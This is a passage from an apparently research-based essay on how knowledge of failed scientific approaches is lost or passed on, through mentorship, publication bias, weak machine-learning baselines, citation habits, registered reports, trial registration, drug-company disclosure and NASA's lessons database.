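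Conceptual puzzles differ from failed approaches. A student can spend a week on the meaning of probability without hearing about any abandoned approach, while someone doing hard calculations soon finds out which methods break down. Oppenheimer's lectures on the uncertainty principle covered both, but Kaiser did not count such material separately. He found that teachers of crowded classes dropped material that takes long to explain and is hard to mark. Explanations of why an approach failed usually have both problems, so teachers probably dropped them too, although nobody has measured this.

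Growing student numbers also affected which problems physicists worked on. In the early 1950s Berkeley dismissed a young theorist after a year and a half, although the head of department was satisfied with both his research and his teaching. The theorist worked on difficult points in quantum field theory, and the department, with more than two hundred graduate students, needed people whose research would supply thesis topics that were "not unduly difficult or too time-consuming". Students in a department that selects its staff this way will be less likely to meet someone who knows the hardest problems from experience.

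Students could not easily make up for this by reading. The *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, printed fewer than 5,000 pages in 1951 and more than 30,000 in 1974. Its editor, Samuel Goudsmit, complained in 1964 that most articles seemed to be for a few specialists, or even read like memoranda by the author to himself. In 1960 the American Institute of Physics gave 36 graduate students the first pages of 15 physics articles, with titles and authors blacked out, and asked them to find each article in a subject index. Kaiser reports that, depending on the index, they needed an average of 1.4 to 6.2 minutes per article and followed 10 to 18 false leads. Unlike a student wondering whether anybody had tried an idea before, they already knew that each article existed and what was in it.

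### What students lose when professors leave

Several large studies test whether teachers affect their students' later careers and publications. None recorded what mentors told students about approaches that had failed, so the studies can show that good mentors give students something valuable, but cannot show directly that mentors passed on knowledge of failures.

Good students choose good departments and would probably have done well elsewhere too, which makes it hard to tell how much their teachers helped. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) avoids this problem by studying departments that suddenly became worse for reasons unrelated to their students. In April 1933 the new Nazi government passed a law to remove Jewish and politically suspect civil servants, and it reached universities because most professors were civil servants. In 1933 and 1934, German universities lost 41 of their 224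 mathematics professors. Those 41 were younger than their colleagues and made up 18 percent of the professors, but they produced 47 percent of the output when papers were weighted by citations. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 mathematicians, while 15 of the 33 departments lost nobody.

Waldinger followed all 690 people he had records of earning a mathematics doctorate from a German university between 1923 and 1938. He measured a department's quality by how often other researchers cited its professors' papers from 1925 to 1932. He then compared the change in students' results at departments that lost professors with the change at other departments. Most of the dismissed professors emigrated at once and could no longer supervise, and most of their posts stayed empty for years. In some departments the dismissed professors were less cited than those who stayed, so average quality rose, and Waldinger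 could study both rises and falls in quality. He also adjusted for the number of students per professor.

| Outcome for the student | Average | Effect of a department one standard deviation better |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a leading journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Later became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Had at least one citation in a lifetime | 30% | +16 percentage points |
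| Number of lifetime citations | 11 | +6.3 |

These effects are large, and the study's design makes it hard to explain them by the students' own talent. It is less clear what the students lost, because a department with better mathematicians gives its students better advice about what to work on and what to avoid, but also better seminars, contacts and letters of recommendation. Waldinger measured whole departments, so he could not separate the influence of a student's own supervisor from that of the rest of the department.

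The loss fell mainly on beginners. In *Peer Effects in Science*, a companion study of the same dismissals, Waldinger found that established professors' output depended on the quality of their co-authors, wherever those co-authors worked, but not on the quality of the local department. Experienced researchers can get advice from a network outside their university, which most doctoral students don't have yet. This fits what Collins and others saw in laboratories, where outsiders with nothing to trade found it hard to get help.

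### What prizewinners' students learn

Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, tried to isolate what an individual mentor contributes. They collected the records of 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics between 1960 and 2017. They grouped mentors who were similar on eleven measures, including field, citations, number of students and rank of university. Each group included one mentor who later won a scientific prize. Students who chose a supervisor before the prize could not have known who would win, so the future winners should have attracted students no better than those of the other mentors in their group.

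The students of future prizewinners were 5.2 times as likely to win prizes themselves and 4.4 times as likely to enter the US National Academy of Sciences. When Ma and colleagues adjusted for other differences, these figures fell to 2.1 and 1.4. The smaller figures are hard to interpret because the adjustment includes how often other scientists cited the student, which good mentoring may have increased. The unadjusted figures may be too high because students may have noticed that a mentor was unusually good before any prize committee did. Prizewinning mentors can also nominate former students for prizes.

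Ma and colleagues checked whether the two groups of students started out equal. Their first jobs were at universities of similar rank, but the students of future prizewinners were behind for about ten years, with 28 citations a year compared with 37, before they overtook the others. This counts against the idea that the future prizewinners simply had better connections, since connections should help students most at the start.

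Ma and colleagues suggest that these mentors may have passed on tacit knowledge, such as how to choose a problem and frame a question, but they did not measure this. Their data show only that future prizewinners' students did better. Kellogg Insight's *What's the Secret Ingredient to Great Mentorship?* (2020), an article from Uzzi's own business school, makes the stronger claim that mentors who pass on tacit knowledge are more likely to produce stars.

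Students did best when they worked on topics different from their mentor's and wrote few of their papers with the mentor. If mentors helped mainly by warning students about dead ends in the mentor's specialty, students who stayed in that specialty should have benefited most. The result fits better with mentors teaching a general sense of which problems are worth attempting, which students can apply to a new subject. But the most capable students may also be the ones who work independently, and prize committees like originality, so the finding does not show that specific warnings were useless.

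### How many students a mentor has

Mentors with many students may also have less to give each one. Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral (2010), in *The role of mentorship on protégé performance*, studied 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960, using the Mathematics Genealogy Project, a database of who supervised whom. They measured success by how many doctoral students each mathematician went on to train. This measure is odd, but in their data it rises with the number of papers published and is much higher for members of the National Academy of Sciences.

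To work out what to expect if mentors made no difference, they made 1,000 random versions of the family tree, keeping everyone's graduation date and number of students but shuffling who had trained whom. Students of mentors who trained only one or two people went on to train 37 percent more students than expected. Among mentors who trained ten or more, students from the first third of the mentor's career trained 29 percent more than expected, and those from the last third trained 31 percent fewer.

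Busy mentors may spend less time on each student as their careers go on. But Malmgren and colleagues also consider that ambitious students may seek out rising mathematicians early, and that less ambitious ones may come later. Their data cannot separate these explanations. Ma and colleagues found a similar pattern in four fields, where students did worse if their mentor had more students or if they graduated later than the mentor's other students. Their data cannot separate the explanations either. The difference matters to any fast-growing field, because giving each experienced person more students means that each student learns less if attention is the cause, but need not do any harm if students merely sort themselves among mentors.

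Students can get more attention by having more than one supervisor. Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, studied more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and neighbouring parts of physics and chemistry, and found that students with several supervisors later trained more students of their own. Henrich's model would predict a benefit, because a learner with two teachers can copy the better one. Students whose supervisors came from very different specialties, however, were more likely to train many students and also more likely to train none. Wuestman and colleagues think that combining unrelated expertise often fails and occasionally produces something new. These students may also have nobody who knows from experience whether their combination has failed before.

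## Counts of textbooks, papers and citations

Students without a mentor to warn them about a failed approach may still read about it. First, someone has to write the failure up and report it fairly, and later authors have to read, believe and teach it. Researchers have counted how much gets lost at each step, but never for the same set of failures. The counts come from social science, machine learning, medicine and psychology, so nobody can multiply them to work out what share of failures reaches a student.

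### Studies that nobody writes up

The file drawer is hard to measure because unpublished studies leave few traces. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, avoided this problem by using an archive that lists every study, published or not, from Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences. This American programme pays for survey experiments, in which randomly chosen groups of people see different versions of a questionnaire. Reviewers select the proposals, and each study must have enough participants to detect the effect it is looking for, so a negative result is hard to blame on a poor study. The team found out what had happened to 221 studies from 2002 to 2012, partly by emailing the researchers behind more than 100 studies that they could not trace. They called a study's result strong if most of its hypotheses held up, and negative if most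 did not.

| Result | Studies | Never written up | Written up but not published | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 91 | 4% | 34% | 62% |
| Mixed | 82 | 12% | 39% | 49% |
| Negative | 48 | 65% | 15% | 21% |

Most of the loss happened before anyone submitted the work to a journal. Of the studies that were written up, 59 percent of those with negative results and 64 percent of those with strong results were published. That difference could easily be due to chance, but with only 17 negative papers, a moderate bias could also have gone undetected.

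Franco and colleagues then classified 26 emails from researchers who had obtained a negative result and not written it up. Fifteen thought that no journal would want the result, even if they themselves found it interesting. Nine had given it a lower priority and worked on other things. The remaining two had published papers that contradicted their negative results, using data from smaller, less representative samples to support their original hypotheses.

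In this sample, a strong result was about three times as likely to be published as a negative one, a milder bias than the one that lets false claims become accepted in Nissen's model. There are also signs of improvement. In *Knowledge Production Processes*, Moniz, Druckman and Freese (2023) surveyed people who had applied to the same programme between late 2012 and early 2018. Among those who received funding, only 28 percent of negative results stayed unwritten, compared with 65 percent before. Their 2025 version, *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments*, also describes the problem as substantially smaller than in the previous decade.

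The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the two studies categorized results differently. The survey asked only whether the main hypothesis had reached statistical significance, with no category for mixed results. It therefore counted 43 percent of results as negative, about twice the share in the first study, and some of those would probably have counted as mixed there. If the first study's negative and mixed results are combined, 32 percent stayed unwritten, hardly more than the survey's 28 percent.

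In the later survey, journals accepted about four in five of the papers that funded researchers submitted, whether the result was positive or negative. Moniz and colleagues conclude that many researchers wrongly expect journals to reject negative results. But researchers may submit only their most convincing negative results, in which case equal acceptance rates would not show that journals are neutral.

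Counts of published articles suggest a much stronger filter. In *It must be very hard to publish null results*, Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026) used language models to classify 101,475 political science articles from 156 journals. Among the articles that used statistics, fewer than 2 percent had abstracts reporting only negative results, and more than 90 percent highlighted a positive one. Yet most studies in the field are too small to reliably detect the effects they are looking for, so most of their tests should come out negative. Briggs and colleagues used assumptions about study size and the share of true hypotheses to estimate that a positive result is 10 to 100 times as likely to be published as a negative one.

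That is far more than the threefold difference between the survey experiments, but the two figures measure different things. Franco's team followed whole studies, while an abstract also reflects which results its authors chose to mention, and perhaps how many analyses they tried before one gave a positive result. Briggs and colleagues cannot separate these causes. Their figure is probably the better guide to what newcomers see, because many readers read only the abstract. They found modestly more negative results in studies whose authors had registered their plans in advance.

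*What 11,000 researchers said about null results*, a report on a survey that the publisher Springer Nature ran at the end of 2024, states that 85 percent of respondents thought it was important to share failures. Of those who had obtained negative results, 68 percent had shared some, but only 30 percent had submitted any to a journal. Other ways of sharing presumably included many talks and conversations, which don't help newcomers who weren't there.

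### New methods and weak competitors

In machine learning, a failure often means a new method does no better than an old one. Researchers can still publish the new method as a success if they compare it with a poor version of the old one, known as a weak baseline.

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed machine-learning attempts to solve the equations that describe the flow of liquids and gases. This research aims to get a sufficiently accurate answer faster than standard numerical methods can. Of 82 articles, 76 (93 percent) claimed to beat the standard methods, but 60 of those 76 (79 percent) used a weak baseline. One example of a weak baseline is a standard program set to a much higher accuracy than necessary, which makes a rough machine-learning solution look fast by comparison.

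Some of the 60 might have beaten a strong baseline as well as a weak one, but readers cannot tell which. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) summarises McGreivy and Hakim's conclusion that negative results are missing because researchers almost never publish them, not because machine learning almost always wins. A student who trusted this literature would think the approach nearly always works, and might blame their own code when it didn't.

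More recent counts have found similar problems elsewhere in machine learning. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews research on SMOTE, a technique that generates artificial examples of a rare category to help a program learn to recognise it. Of 69 studies that proposed a new method, 68 reported that their method was the best overall. Whenever a later study compared its own method with one of these winners, it ranked its own higher. A newcomer who read all 69 would therefore find it very hard to tell which methods are dead ends. Only one study reported no advantage over simple baselines, and it was also the only one with a protocol registered in advance.

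Authors can also make a method look better by leaving out stronger competitors. DEAP is a widely used dataset for detecting emotions from brain and body signals. *The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation* (2025) reviewed research that uses DEAP and found that only 4 of 21 papers acknowledged earlier results better than their own.

Some of this may be due to ignorance. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) examined papers on methods that learn from networks of connected items, such as molecules. In 67 percent of them, at least one older method got a score significantly below one that another paper had already reported for it. The rate was lower on a set of tests whose organisers maintain a public list of the best results. This would make sense if some authors don't know about the better scores, but a public list also makes it easier for reviewers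 to catch authors who know about them and leave them out.

Finding a decent baseline may no longer take much work. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026), researchers had language models build simple baselines for 36 prediction tasks from studies in major scientific journals. On 12 of them, the automatic baseline did at least as well as the published deep-learning method. The original reviewers could have asked for such a comparison, but doing it by hand would have taken days.

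### Trials that ignored earlier trials

Even a well-reported result is useful only if the next team finds it. Medicine is a good field in which to check whether teams find earlier results, because reviewers often collect all the trials of a treatment and pool their results in a meta-analysis. Readers can then see which earlier trials each trial report could have cited.

In *A Systematic Examination of the Citation of Prior Research in Reports of Randomized, Controlled Trials* (2011), Karen Robinson and Steven Goodman checked the reference lists of 1,523 trials from 227 meta-analyses. The typical trial report cited only about a fifth of the earlier trials on the same question. Of the 1,101 reports with at least five earlier trials to cite, 23 percent cited none and another 23 percent cited only one. The typical report cited two earlier trials, however many there were.

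Some of these omissions are defensible. Meta-analysts grouped the trials later, and the trial authors may have thought some earlier work too different from theirs to cite. Some journals also limit the length of reference lists. But neither reason explains very well why so many authors who had five or more earlier trials to cite mentioned none of them.

In *Randomized controlled trials of aprotinin in cardiac surgery* (2005), Dean Fergusson and colleagues combined the results of 64 trials of aprotinin, a drug that reduces bleeding during heart operations. The trials dated from 1987 to 2002, and the researchers added them in order of publication. By the twelfth trial, in 1992, the combined evidence clearly showed that the drug reduced the need for blood transfusions. Researchers then published 52 more trials, in which many patients in the comparison groups went without a drug known to reduce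 bleeding. The typical report cited a fifth of the earlier trials. Only 7 of 44 later reports cited the largest trial, which had 1,784 patients and was 28 times the size of a typical one.

These researchers overlooked a success, and failures are probably even easier to overlook because fewer of them reach print, though the study does not test that. Some of the later teams may also have known the answer about bleeding and been interested in doses or side effects. Safety did turn out to be a serious open question. In 2008 a large trial, also led by Fergusson, found more deaths among patients on aprotinin than among those on two alternative drugs. But dozens of small trials were a poor way to detect that difference, and a team that had added up the earlier evidence would have seen that safety was the question worth studying.

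### Citations after a failed replication

Researchers may read about a failure and carry on as before. Psychologists have been able to study this since the early 2010s, when they began repeating well-known experiments on a large scale and many did not give the original result.

Tom Hardwicke and colleagues (2021), in *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, examined four famous findings that large replications by many laboratories had strongly contradicted. They read the papers that cited the original studies and judged whether each citation was favourable. After the replications appeared, favourable citations declined slightly and unfavourable ones became slightly more common. Most papers that cited an original study did not mention the replication. Of the papers that cited both and still favoured the original, about half gave a reason.

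That last group may have been right, since an original finding can still hold if the failed replication differed from the study in some way that matters. But readers of the papers that never mentioned the replication couldn't judge that for themselves.

Paul von Hippel's *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (2022) used a larger and less selective sample. It tracked citations to 98 articles from 2008 that a single project had tried to replicate, publishing its results in 2015. Articles that failed to replicate lost only 5 to 9 percent of their citations relative to those that replicated, and the true loss could have been zero. Fewer than 3 percent of the papers that cited an original article also cited the replication.

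This may exaggerate how stubborn psychologists are. The project reported all its replications in one paper, so someone who looked up an original article might not come across it. The project also tried to replicate each finding only once, which provides weaker evidence than the many-laboratory replications in Hardwicke's study. But newcomers still usually find the original paper first, and they can't learn from it that a later replication failed.

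### Textbooks on heart attacks

In *A Comparison of Results of Meta-analyses of Randomized Control Trials and Recommendations of Clinical Experts* (1992), Elliott Antman and colleagues pooled the trials of each heart attack treatment year by year. They then compared the results with what experts were recommending in textbooks and review articles at the time.

Textbooks were slow to adopt treatments that worked and to drop ones that didn't. By about 1973, pooled trials showed that clot-dissolving drugs reduced deaths, but most experts didn't recommend them until roughly 13 years later. Doctors also often gave patients lidocaine after a heart attack to prevent dangerous heart rhythms. Trials never showed that this saved lives, and deaths were if anything slightly more common with the drug, but experts were still recommending it around 1990.

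A textbook author could explain convincingly why lidocaine ought to work, because it suppresses some abnormal heart rhythms that can kill. The evidence against using it came from a set of trials with unimpressive results, none of which was conclusive alone. Kuhn complained that textbooks leave out discarded ideas. Here students learned a failed idea as current practice, which is arguably worse.

Textbook authors don't deserve all the blame for the delay. Hardly anyone was pooling trials in the 1970s, so an author who looked at the evidence on clot-dissolving drugs in 1973 would have seen small studies that seemed to disagree. Somebody had to combine the results before there was a clear lesson to teach. The same is probably true of many dead ends in other fields, where each failed attempt looks inconclusive until someone compares them all.

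### The age of citations in AI research

Nobody has made a comparable study of textbooks in AI, but several groups have measured the age of the papers AI researchers cite. In *Forgotten Knowledge* (2023), Singh, Rungta and colleagues analysed about 71,500 papers on natural language processing, the part of AI that deals with human language. The share of citations to work at least ten years old reached about 30 percent in 2014, then fell to 17.5 percent by 2021.

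Reference lists also became 42 percent longer over those seven years, and these figures suggest that researchers were still citing nearly as many old works as before, along with many more new ones. A paper with 20 references in 2014 would have cited about six old works. A similar paper in 2021 would have had 28 references, of which about five were old.

Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, think this is to be expected in a fast-growing field. They analysed about 300,000 papers that researchers in 15 fields posted online from 2013 to 2022. Citations became younger in the fastest-growing fields and generally older in slow-growing ones.

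| Field | Papers in 2022 compared with 2013 | Average age of citations in 2013 | Average age of citations in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language processing | 33 times as many | 10.9 years | 6.2 years |
| Computer vision | 22 times | 9.5 years | 5.9 years |
| Machine learning | 20 times | 10.9 years | 7.6 years |
| Cryptography and security | 6 times | 9.7 years | 7.6 years |
| Data structures and algorithms | 1.8 times | 13.0 years | 14.2 years |
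| High-energy physics (phenomenology) | 1.1 times | 10.3 years | 13.7 years |

A low share of old citations is not by itself a sign of neglect, because growth alone can produce one. Suppose a field's output has long grown by a fraction g each year, and authors choose their references at random from everything published so far. The share of references that are at least T years old is then 1/(1 + g)^T, the same as the share of people with at least T years' experience in a growing field that nobody leaves. Nguyen and Eger report that submissions to the main conferences on language processing rose from 664 in 2013 to 3,378 in 2022, or about 20 percent a year. At that rate, 16 percent of references would be at least ten years old, close to the 17.5 percent that Singh and colleagues found. The match is partly luck, because authors do not choose at random and the field probably grew more slowly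 before 2013.

In *Citation Amnesia*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024) disagree that growth is the main cause. They sampled a database of about 240 million papers and found that many fields had recently begun to cite less old work. The decline from the peak was largest in language processing, at 12.8 percent, and machine learning, at 5.5 percent, but mathematics, which has grown much more slowly than AI, also declined by 2.8 percent. However, Nguyen and Eger found that citations were getting older in the one branch of mathematics they examined.

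Wahle and colleagues also tried to remove the effect of growth by dividing the average age of citations by the logarithm of the number of papers, and still found a decline of 10.4 percent in language processing. This doesn't work because the divisor gets larger as a field grows, which makes any decline look bigger. Their historical evidence is better. Computer science grew between 2000 and 2010 while its citations became older, so growth does not always have the effect that Nguyen and Eger describe. But online archives and search engines were making old papers much easier to find in those years, which may have outweighed the effect of growth.

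Growth therefore probably explains much, but perhaps not all, of the change in AI. By 2020 the decline was levelling off in most of the AI fields that Nguyen and Eger studied. There is little reason to expect a reversal while the literature keeps expanding. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) report in *Reproducibility* that the number of publications in information and computer science rose by 72 percent between 2019 and 2024, compared with 13 percent in mathematics.

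Even if the change is a natural result of growth, newcomers may be worse off. A student who follows the references in a recent paper now has to pick out about five old works from 28, and will probably read fewer of them. But some old work deserves to be forgotten, as Wahle and colleagues acknowledge, and a recent review may explain an old failure better than the original paper did. None of these studies recorded whether the old papers described successes or failures.

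### What a citation can show

Citations are weak evidence of what the citing author knows. People cite papers they have only skimmed, and they often don't cite sources for things that everyone in the field takes for granted. Singh and colleagues define "citational amnesia" as a tendency not to cite enough relevant good work from the past, but they admit that nobody can measure it directly, because only an expert can judge what is relevant and good. Authors may also leave out a paper they know well because it makes their own work look less original.

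Knowledge of failure is especially hard to see in citations, because researchers who avoid a dead end after reading about it seldom cite the warning. Robinson and Goodman could examine only teams that ran another trial. Their data omit teams that read the earlier trials and decided another was unnecessary, so the counts may make researchers look less well informed than they are.

Citations are better evidence of what readers can learn from a paper than of what the researchers knew. Every team that tested aprotinin after 1992 may have known about the largest trial. But many of their reports did not cite it, and a student who relied on one of those would have had to learn about the trial elsewhere.

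## Trials of ways to record and share failures

Journals, regulators and government agencies have tried several ways to get failures recorded and shared. These work only if people record their failures and someone then acts on the records, but most evaluations have measured only whether people record failures.

### Registered reports

Most of the negative results that Franco's team traced never reached a journal, often because the researchers who got them expected rejection. A registered report removes that worry, because the journal accepts the article based on its question and method before anyone knows the result.

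*Practical routes to preregistration* (2025) describes the procedure. Before collecting any data, the authors submit their hypotheses, methods and planned analyses. If the editor and reviewers think the study can answer an interesting question, the journal grants "in principle acceptance", a promise to publish the finished paper whatever the result, as long as the authors follow the plan. They can make only minor changes to the plan, with the editor's approval, but they may add analyses they thought of later. The journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it.

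Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. A paper's first hypothesis was supported in 96 percent of the ordinary papers, but in only 44 percent of the registered reports.

The two groups of papers may not have tested comparable hypotheses. Researchers may choose registered reports when they doubt that a hypothesis is true, and many early registered reports repeated older studies that somebody distrusted. Either would lower the share of positive results in registered reports even if journals had no bias. But neither explains the 96 percent rate in the other papers. Psychologists commonly aim for a study large enough to detect a true effect 80 percent of the time, so even if every hypothesis were true, only about 80 percent of such studies would give positive results. The 44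 percent rate for registered reports is much more plausible. If those studies detect 90 percent of true effects and wrongly support 5 percent of false hypotheses, that rate means that a little under half of the hypotheses were true.

Other researchers have tried to compare registered reports with similar ordinary papers. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, matched each of 170 registered reports to two ordinary papers, and the registered reports still supported fewer hypotheses. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers reviewed 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports as more rigorous and found no difference in novelty or creativity, which counts against the idea that the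 format attracts only dull questions.

Parapsychology, the study of supposed psychic powers, offers an unusual check on registered reports, which journals accept based on their study plans. If these powers do not exist, every hypothesis that predicts them is false, so it hardly matters which ones researchers choose to register. By the usual standard, about 5 percent of tests should be positive by chance. The *European Journal of Parapsychology* began accepting registered reports in the 1970s. *Registered reports: an early example and analysis* (2019) compares 25 of them with 35 ordinary papers. It found that 8.4 percent of tests in the registered reports were positive, which is compatible with chance, compared with 28.4 percent in the ordinary papers.

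Filing a plan in advance, without a journal's promise to publish, seems to help less. *Study preregistration: an early example and analysis* (2026) examines such a registry for parapsychology. Its registered studies supported 16 percent of their hypotheses, a smaller share than in unregistered studies but larger than chance should produce. Only 38 of the 53 studies registered as tests of a hypothesis had posted results, although some of the others may have been unfinished. *Preregistration in practice* (2023) cites two comparisons from psychology, by Schäfer and Schwarz and by Toth and colleagues. Both mixed registered reports with studies that had only a filed plan, and found smaller gaps than Scheel's team did.

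| Comparison | Type of registration | Positive results, registered | Positive results, other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues, psychology | Registered reports | 44% | 96% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz, psychology | Both types | 64% | 79% |
| Toth and colleagues, psychology | Both types | 48% | 66% |
| *Registered reports*, parapsychology | Registered reports | 8.4% | 28.4% |
| *Study preregistration*, parapsychology | Filed plans | 16% | 46.6% |

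Registered reports therefore get failures into print, but it is much less clear whether anyone acts on those failures. O'Mahony found few differences in how often registered reports and conventional papers are cited, which suggests that registered reports are read. Within each kind, though, papers with more positive findings were cited more often.

The format also suits only research whose method a team can settle in advance. A programmer who tries a dozen versions of an idea in a month, changing each one based on how the last one failed, has no fixed plan to submit.

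### Registration of medical trials

A medical trial usually measures many things, such as deaths, heart attacks and blood pressure. If a useless drug has a 5 percent chance of looking good on any one measure, it has a 40 percent chance of looking good on at least one of ten unrelated measures. Researchers who can decide afterwards which measure counts can often report a failed trial as a success. Trial registration makes them name the main outcome publicly beforehand.

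Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, compared trial results from before and after registration became normal. They identified 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease that one US government institute had funded since 1970. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) showed a benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8 percent) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

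Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the main one. If the researchers had been free to choose which measure to report as the main one, the success rate after 2000 might have looked much like the earlier one.

Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations:

- Later trials might have compared new drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos. But the share that used a placebo hardly changed, from 60 to 64 percent.
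- Companies might have had less influence. But 23 of the 25 later trials had some industry support, which would tend to favour positive results.
- Journals might have become readier to publish failures. But nearly all trials of this size reach print anyway.
- Drug companies might have run out of good ideas. But nearly all the trials tested treatments that had already shown promise in earlier studies.

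Better routine care is harder to rule out as an explanation, because a new drug has less room to help when patients in the comparison group already do well. The institute also became more involved in designing the trials at about the same time.

Early trials also more often measured stand-ins for health, such as the width of an artery, which may be easier to improve than survival. This explains little of the drop, because success also fell among the listed trials that counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes or similar events. Of these, 7 of 14 showed a benefit before 2000, and 1 of 21 did afterwards.

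Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the change. They had only 55 trials, and other changes around 2000 could have contributed. Registration probably still contributed, because it removes a known way of producing false successes.

People acted on at least one of these results. Many doctors had believed that hormone treatment after menopause protected women's hearts. The Women's Health Initiative, one of the trials on the list, found that a common combination of hormones did harm, and many women stopped taking it. Kaplan and Irvin cite an economic analysis that estimated the trial returned about $140 for each dollar spent on it.

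### When a rival's drug fails

Drug companies have much stronger reasons than most academics to follow each other's failures. Estimates of the average cost of a medium-sized Phase 2 trial, usually the first serious test of whether a drug works, range from $13 million to $80 million. *Trials and Terminations* (Krieger, 2021) examined what companies do when a competitor gives up on a drug. The data covered more than 10,000 projects in Phase 2 between 1997 and 2014, each an attempt to treat one disease with one drug.

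How a company responded to a competitor's failure depended on how similar the two projects were. If the failed drug targeted the same disease and acted on the body in the same way, the company became more than twice as likely to end its own project within the next six months. If the drug acted in the same way but targeted a different disease, the rate at which companies ended their projects rose by about 17 percent. If it targeted the same disease but worked differently, the rate did not change on average. In that case, the company learns little about its own drug and benefits from having one fewer competitor.

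In 2018, Incyte announced that its cancer drug epacadostat had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a trial of a similar drug, citing a competitor's failure. Bristol-Myers Squibb dropped three trials of another similar drug, which it had obtained by buying a company for $1.25 billion.

Krieger found several signs that companies were learning from their competitors' failures, and that the pattern was not mainly due to similar drugs failing independently at about the same time. Companies began abandoning projects at a higher rate only after the competitor's announcement. The effect was also about the same among projects too recent for most to have finished their own trials. Companies with drugs in Phase 3, the last stage before approval, ignored failures in Phase 2, as one would expect if they already had better evidence of their own.

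Krieger roughly estimates that if companies had not learned from each other, the projects would have spent a combined 420 or so more years in trials, at a cost of more than $2 billion. Nobody knows how many of the abandoned drugs would have worked, so the estimate does not show that the money was well saved. Companies often know only that another company's trial failed, because the details may appear years later or never. They can therefore make the mistake in Zollman's model, where everyone drops a good option after a few bad results.

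Krieger also found that companies put riskier projects into trials when many competitors were testing the same mechanism, perhaps because they expected to learn from the competitors' results when to stop. This may be sensible for each company but leave too few exploring anything different.

### When firms wait for each other's results

In Akcigit and Liu's model, firms hide their dead ends unless somebody pays them to report. The US government has instead tried to compel reporting. A 2007 law required companies to publish the results of many clinical trials, but officials barely enforced it, and it exempted drugs that never won approval. A new rule ended that exemption in January 2017. Companies now generally have a year to report and can face fines of up to $10,000 a day if they don't.

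Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues found in *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development* that the rule led companies to report more failures. The share of unsuccessful Phase 2 trials reported within two years rose from 60 percent before 2017 to 75 percent afterwards, while the share for successful trials rose from 85 to 92 percent. Many of the reports on failed trials appeared around the one-year deadline, so the threat of a fine probably mattered.

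But drug development also slowed. The median Phase 2 trial took about 700 days before the rule and about 900 after it. The share of small Phase 1 safety trials that companies followed with another trial within a year fell from nearly 70 percent to below 50 percent. Cunningham and colleagues think companies were waiting to see how their competitors' drugs turned out.

Their model shows why a company might do so. Suppose a trial costs $20 million and has a 30 percent chance of producing a drug worth $100 million. Running it now is worth $10 million on average. The company could instead let a competitor test a similar drug first, although the delay would make its own project worth 40 percent less. If the competitor's drug fails, the company's chance of success drops to 6 percent. Its trial would then lose $14 million on average, so it cancels. The competitor fails 70 percent of the time, so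 always learning the result would save the company an average of $9.8 million. If α is the chance that the competitor's result becomes public, the value of waiting, in millions of dollars, is:

0.6 × (10 + 9.8α)

In this example, which uses invented figures, increasing openness (α) from 60 to 75 percent raises the value of waiting from $9.5 million to $10.4 million, enough to make the company wait instead of starting its trial at once. If both companies prefer to go second, the first trial may start late.

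The evidence for deliberate waiting is indirect. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that trials may have become slower or more expensive after 2017 for other reasons. Stronger evidence is that after the rule took effect, but not before, companies were less likely to start a Phase 2 trial while several similar trials had finished but not yet reported. Whether the rule did more good than harm depends on how many pointless trials it prevented and how many useful drugs it delayed, and nobody has yet established either number.

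### NASA's database of lessons

NASA has kept an online database of lessons from its projects since 1994. After two spacecraft failed at Mars in 1999, an internal report urged managers to add lessons during their projects and to look up earlier ones. A survey by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, soon found that only 23 percent of managers had ever entered a lesson, according to Government Executive's *NASA managers not sharing lessons learned, report says* (2002).

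Ten years later, the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (2012) surveyed the managers of 28 projects launched between 2005 and 2011. Twelve had contributed lessons. Sixteen had used the database, but only six of them found it useful. One manager had found nothing helpful, "but we were able to say that we had checked this box". Managers complained that the database was out of date and hard to search, and that its lessons came from projects very unlike theirs.

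NASA had also weakened its rules in 2007. Before then, managers had to contribute lessons throughout a project. Afterwards, they had to do so only at the end, when much of the team had left and some managers had not been there for the early stages. Only 10 of the 28 managers knew about the requirement. One said that writing up lessons was in effect unpaid extra work on projects already short of time and money.

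Money for the database made little difference to how many lessons NASA centers contributed. Between 2008 and 2010, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California received $70,000 for this work and contributed 35 lessons. The Glenn Research Center in Ohio received about $470,000, part of it for agency-wide activities, and contributed 5. Both had set up the committees that NASA's rules required, but JPL also had its own process for collecting lessons, which applied to all its projects.

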